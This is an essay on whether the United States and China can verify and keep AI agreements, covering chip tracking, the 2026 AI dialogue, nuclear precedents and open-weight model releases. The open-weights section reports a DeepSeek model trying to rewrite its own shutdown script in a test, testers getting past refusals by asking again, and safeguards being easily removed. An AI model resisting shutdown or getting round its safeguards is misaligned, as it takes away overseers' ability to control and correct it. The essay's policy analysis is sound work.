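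Some simpler tools already exist. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to exchange signals with the company's servers. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a trusted server and a chip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow answer doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because its owner could delay the answer on purpose.

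Methods for verifying the software inside weapons are the least ready. An army could replace a drone's program the day after an inspector approved it. Lamberth and Scharre discuss putting the approved code in hardware that nobody can rewrite, or fitting monitors that report every change. They warn that an ordinary update on the eve of a conflict could set off the monitors and lead other states to assume that the army was breaking the agreement. They also mention software that could prove a program keeps the rules without revealing its contents, which would avoid Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, but they treat it as a possibility for the future.

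Dodge and Hochberg object that inspectors have nothing to count in AI. This is a strong objection to a ban on particular uses of a model but a weak one to a limit on large training runs, because inspectors would count chips. Dodge and Hochberg can hardly deny that chips are countable, since their own policy depends on keeping chips away from China, and customs officers need to know where the chips are just as treaty inspectors would.

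The same comparison shows that both policies are far from working. American officials cannot say how many chips Megaspeed received, and every smuggled chip would be undeclared under a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre answer that a system that misses some chips can still succeed because a cheater needs to collect many chips in one place. That is true for the largest training runs, but not for a model that uses a few hundred chips to plan missile strikes.

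Denying China chips could also make a later agreement harder to verify. While China depends on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, outsiders can check its declarations against sales records. As Chinese factories replace those chips, the records will cover a smaller share of China's supply, and inspectors will need access to the factories. This matters to advocates of tighter controls who also hope to negotiate later, as Anthropic does. However, chip factories are few and large, so watching them would be easier than searching for finished chips.

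### Whether either side would keep its word

The hacking agreement of September 2015 is a closer precedent for an AI agreement than China's record in trade, which people usually cite when they claim that China would cheat. Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal secrets for their own firms. Like AI, hacking involves software that anyone can copy and operations that are hard to trace. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while after the agreement, although the decline had begun in 2014. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

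That record supports Dodge and Hochberg to some extent. The agreement had no inspectors, the stolen secrets were valuable, and China faced limited consequences when it was caught, so cheating was the expected result under the formula above. The record is weaker evidence of how China would treat a promise it has its own reasons to keep, such as one to control its nuclear weapons or to stop terrorists from getting a pathogen.

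The two countries also have a poor record on military conduct and communication. Their armed forces agreed in 2014 on rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but in 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky approaches to American ones in two years, more than in the previous decade. Beijing blames American surveillance flights near its coast. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Some Chinese strategists worry that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to take more risks near China, so an AI channel could fail when it was needed even if neither side had lied.

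Beijing has doubts about American promises too. The United States left the ABM Treaty legally and openly, but in 2018 it abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. A Chinese official might reasonably expect an AI agreement to last only until the president who signed it leaves office. Verification would not address that concern. An agreement is more likely to survive a change of president if both sides keep finding it useful, which favours narrow agreements over ambitious ones.

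### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In May 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the first talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States.

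Xi then visited Washington. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which differ slightly. The American text schedules another exchange "by" November and the Chinese text "in" November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still calls it AI. The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

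In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Arms control restrains what states may have or do, while confidence-building measures, such as the accident reports Danzig proposed, aim only to make rivals more transparent to each other. The dialogue and the channel fit the second definition because they don't restrain either country's AI, change the balance between the two countries, or provide any means of verification or enforcement.

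Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement, and nothing since September contradicts that, because under Lonergan's distinction these measures are not arms control. Dodge and Hochberg's warning that China would cheat matters little for a channel that gives nobody an advantage for cheating. But the channel can't contain dangerous capabilities, which is what advocates of cooperation want most. At best it would help with the accidents that worried Danzig.

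A direct channel for raising the alarm would need rules about when to use it. Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue in Shenzhen would cover creating such a channel and sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests could be a modest first step towards verification, since two governments that measure danger the same way can at least agree on what a limit would mean. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Finance and trade officials have led the talks. They can discuss commercial models, but the armed forces and intelligence agencies would be the first to know about a runaway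 cyber weapon.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

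These are very different promises. Using a drone that chooses its own targets during an attack ordered by a general would break the first but not the second. Even the first sets no minimum for how much the human has to do. When American forces used AI to produce about 1,000 targets in a day against Iran, a single officer approving all of them would have had 86 seconds for each, and that would still have counted as human involvement.

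China's published account does not confirm what Bessent said. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep the technology under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. It doesn't contradict Bessent either, and China has supported human control in general terms for years, so he may have described a real conversation that neither side wrote down. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). For now, it is safer to treat the understanding as one official's account than as an agreement that either government could accuse the other of breaking.

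The two leaders disagreed in public on wider rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. In the 1940s, by contrast, Washington proposed international control and Moscow resisted it. The current disagreement fits Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion that the country that is behind wants limits, although China's leaders may also fear losing control of the technology at home.

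It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. In October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and the ministry referred the question to another department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. As of 17 November, the talks were still due. By early December, neither government appeared to have publicly reported that they had happened, though officials may have met privately around the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami.

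## Whether two rivals can stop the spread to others

Even if the United States and China kept an agreement, it would bind only those two governments. Danzig and Abiri also worry about small hostile states, and about criminals and terrorists who would never sign one. Advocates of cooperation think the leading powers can keep dangerous capabilities from these groups only by acting together. The best evidence that rivals can do this is their record of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The spread of armed drones shows that one country's restraint achieves little when others keep selling them.

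### How two rivals limited the bomb

In the 1950s each superpower helped an ally build nuclear weapons. The United States shared designs with Britain, and the Soviet Union trained Chinese scientists and promised China a sample bomb before cutting off aid. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s.

Washington and Moscow then drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. The main obstacle was an American plan to give NATO allies, including West Germany, a share in a nuclear-armed fleet, which the United States let lapse. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts in Geneva, even though American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. Countries that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. The nuclear powers promised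 to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament.

Coe and Vaynman describe this as collusion in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). The superpowers acted much like companies fixing a price. Each could gain by helping an ally get the bomb, but both would lose influence if many countries had it, so each restrained its own allies as long as the other did too.

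In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for sales. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues that the group began with a commercial motive, to keep competition fair. An exporter that insists on inspections loses no business if its competitors insist on them too.

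The superpowers sometimes enforced the policy jointly. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in South Africa, Moscow told Washington, and Western pressure stopped the test. South Africa secretly built six bombs anyway, but later dismantled them.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many governments never wanted the bomb or felt safe under an ally's protection. The treaty also failed when a supplier stayed outside it. Pakistan never signed, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

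### What Atoms for Peace spread

Dodge and Hochberg fear that an AI agreement would spread AI technology, as Atoms for Peace spread nuclear technology. India's nuclear program supports their case. The reactor that produced the plutonium for its 1974 explosion used American heavy water, and the United States had trained many Indian nuclear scientists.

But the superpowers were competing in the 1950s, when each offered reactors and training to win friends, so the programme looks more like part of a race than like the later agreement to withhold technology. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is stronger against the bargain in the treaty itself, because countries gave up the bomb partly in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology, some of which can also help to make bombs. Washington and Beijing would face the same difficulty if poorer countries demanded advanced models in return for accepting limits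 on AI. The difficulty hardly arises if the two governments only agree on what their own companies may release.

### Restraint by one exporter

The United States first used armed drones in combat in 2001 and had few competitors for years. It restricted drone exports. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries set up in 1987, members normally refuse to sell missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The American Reaper drone exceeds both limits, and for years Britain was the only country allowed to buy armed Reapers.

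China was not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime and sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others. Jordan bought Chinese drones after Washington turned it down, then put them up for sale within a few years, which suggests that they were a poor substitute. Turkey was a member, but its Bayraktar TB2 carries too small a payload to fall under the regime's strictest limit. In 2020 the Trump administration loosened its interpretation of the rules, partly because American firms were losing sales. American restraint may have delayed some buyers and kept the best drones from them, but it did not prevent the spread of armed drones.

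An agreement with China might have slowed sales of large drones, but it would have done little about the small commercial ones that the Islamic State group used to drop grenades in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, programmed them not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria, but users found ways to remove the restriction.

Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and to 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. They stress that conflicts spread practical skills, such as how to evade countermeasures, which a cartel cannot learn from the drone alone. They think people have so far carried human skill between conflicts rather than knowledge of AI. AI might make such skills easier to acquire by advising fighters as they work, though it cannot supply explosives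 or practice.

### EternalBlue

A capability can also leak from the country that tried to keep it secret. On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a National Security Agency (NSA) hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Four weeks later the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used the tool to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. In June, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world, including to some Russian companies, and caused about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate.

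Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, so WannaCry's victims had had 59 days to install it. A head start of a few months therefore doesn't automatically protect the public. No agreement with Beijing would have kept EternalBlue secret, but better security at the NSA might have. Telling Microsoft about the flaw years earlier might also have reduced the harm.

A leaked AI model could do more lasting damage than EternalBlue, which exploited one flaw and became less useful as people patched their computers. A capable model can keep finding new flaws. Defenders can use the same model, but criminals change their methods faster than hospitals patch their systems.

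### What happens when a company releases weights

If a developer publicly releases a model's weights, anyone can get the model without stealing it, and the developer can't recall the copies. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but AISI warns that someone with the weights can often easily undo this training.

Tests give slightly different results on how readily Chinese models refuse dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but resisted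 attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

These differences matter mainly when people use a model through its developer's own service. Anyone who runs their own copy can remove its safeguards, however good. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google, but the developers can fix those weaknesses for every user at once.

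The harm that current open models could do is less certain. In July 2026, American and British government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 41 tasks that involved attacking real software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The case against releasing weights therefore rests less on current open models than on their successors, which are likely to match today's closed models within months.

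### One supplier is enough

A nuclear supplier outside the agreement has to find customers and ship equipment to each of them, which takes years and gives others a chance to intervene. But a company that posts a model's weights online supplies everyone who has the hardware to run it. Limits on AI would therefore have to be more complete than nuclear limits to be as effective.

Suppose six companies could each release a dangerous model, and each is 90 percent likely to hold it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all six hold back is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. If two governments decide for all of them, and each is 90 percent likely to forbid the release, the chance rises to 0.9², or 81 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why advocates of cooperation care more about governments than about promises from individual companies.

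The first release also causes nearly all of the harm. In the table below, a country gains 2 in sales and influence by allowing a release, and each country loses 3 if either allows one. The American result comes first.

| | China withholds | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| **US withholds** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **US releases** | −1, −3 | −1, −1 |

The United States does better by withholding if China withholds, but if China releases, the United States might as well release too, since it will suffer the harm anyway. This is a stag hunt, so neither country has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But if the gain from releasing were 4 instead of 2, both would release whatever the other did. The outcome depends on whether each government thinks the danger outweighs the benefits.

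An agreement not to release weights would also be much easier to check than a limit on training, because anyone can see a public release without inspecting a data centre. The governments would still need to agree on which models are too dangerous to release, and a secret sale to a friendly state would be harder to detect. Even so, Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating is a weak objection to this kind of agreement.

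An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind developers elsewhere. Some of them, such as the French company Mistral, also release open models, and more will be able to build a given capability as it gets cheaper. The agreement would therefore delay the spread, perhaps by a useful amount while American and Chinese companies remain well ahead, but other countries would eventually have to join.

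### Whether Beijing wants to restrict release

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) explains why China has allowed its companies to give away their best models. Open models attract users, investors and talent, and may bring business to Chinese cloud services. They suit companies that have too few chips to serve every customer themselves, and they undercut expensive American rivals. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said China must encourage open source, but he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster sees a tension between these aims that Beijing has not resolved.

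Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to crack down on model releases, because Chinese censors and police already monitor the platforms dissidents would have to use to organise. Webster finds attacks on Chinese computers a more plausible reason. A hacker with a Chinese model can attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one, so Beijing has a reason to restrict the most dangerous releases whatever Washington does.

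In 2026, there were several signs of movement toward restricting access to China's top AI models. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. In August, Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws, but gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company withheld the weights because of the cyber risk. The weights were public by 22 October, about ten weeks after the launch, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

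On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Other parts have more to do with protecting Chinese secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists bans on exporting models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve national defence.

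The draft is much gentler on open releases. The official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts technology that is already public. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the draft restricts models with more than two trillion parameters, but future open releases can qualify for automatic licences. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission for open releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared. The draft would let Beijing stop a release, but there is little sign yet that Beijing intends to do so often.

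DeepSeek went further in a policy it published on 3 December. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company will test every model it plans to release without the filters that protect its online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in an outside test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the filters and 12 percent with them.

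The policy sorts models into three levels for each kind of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons:

| Level | Capability | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the best closed ones | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
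| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | The above, and evidence of a wide margin of safety |

These levels rise whenever anyone releases a stronger model. If a less careful company posted a dangerous model, DeepSeek could treat a slightly weaker one of its own as L1. That is reasonable for a single company, because holding back would protect nobody once a stronger model was available. But if every company adopted the same rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all. A shared limit would have to depend on what a model can do, regardless of what other companies have released.

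The United States has not filled this gap. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models reportedly leaves out open ones, and its AI Action Plan encourages companies to release them. If Beijing offered to restrict dangerous releases, Washington would have to change its own policy to accept.

### Votes and signatures

The wider forums mostly discuss how armed forces use AI, rather than who can get it. The United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible military use at a summit in The Hague in 2023. At the third such summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did so.

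Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a United Nations convention on inhumane weapons. In November 2025, a committee of the General Assembly voted 156 to five for a resolution on the subject, with the United States and Russia against. A group of government experts had until the convention's review conference a year later to finish its work on possible rules. Because the convention works by consensus, a single military power can block what almost everyone else wants. A treaty outside the convention could avoid the veto, but it would probably leave out the countries with the most advanced weapons. Rules on autonomous weapons would also not stop a company from releasing a model that finds software flaws.

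Britain's proposal addresses the problem more directly. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote it in 2027 as chair of the G20, which includes the United States and China. Independent checks could help governments agree on which models are dangerous. But the compact has no signatories, and Burnham's list doesn't include a limit on releasing model weights.

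### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", a smaller and more powerful group that would set common standards and put anyone who rejects them at a disadvantage. They think no single country can control AI, and that an arrangement between Washington and Beijing, like the US-Soviet one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would leave out too many capable states and companies.

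The cartel would try to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware, or require them to explain their decisions in a form people can check. Regular audits would check whether members complied. Other countries would have to accept the standards to receive military AI or security guarantees, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes buyers accept inspections.

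Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and can refuse to buy from outsiders. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it stood to lose as much as $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. Governments can also pay for some of the checking, as they do in the Kimberley Process, which tries to stop the sale of diamonds that finance wars.

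But marking military systems would not keep civilian models from terrorists, who don't need a military version. To stop that spread, the cartel would need a different rule, such as a common limit on the capabilities of models whose weights members release. It would also need something valuable to withhold from those who broke the rule, as the nuclear suppliers had with reactors and fuel. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which Vaynman and Volpe do not treat as an effective chokepoint. If they are right, their cartel would have less power over outsiders than the nuclear one did.

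They say their proposed cartel could work only if the first country to build artificial general intelligence gained no overwhelming advantage, secret leads were short, and the rules did not expose companies' secrets. Fast copying helps keep leads short. An American attempt to build a lead of one or two years would work against that, and would give Beijing more reason to let its companies undercut American ones by giving their models away.
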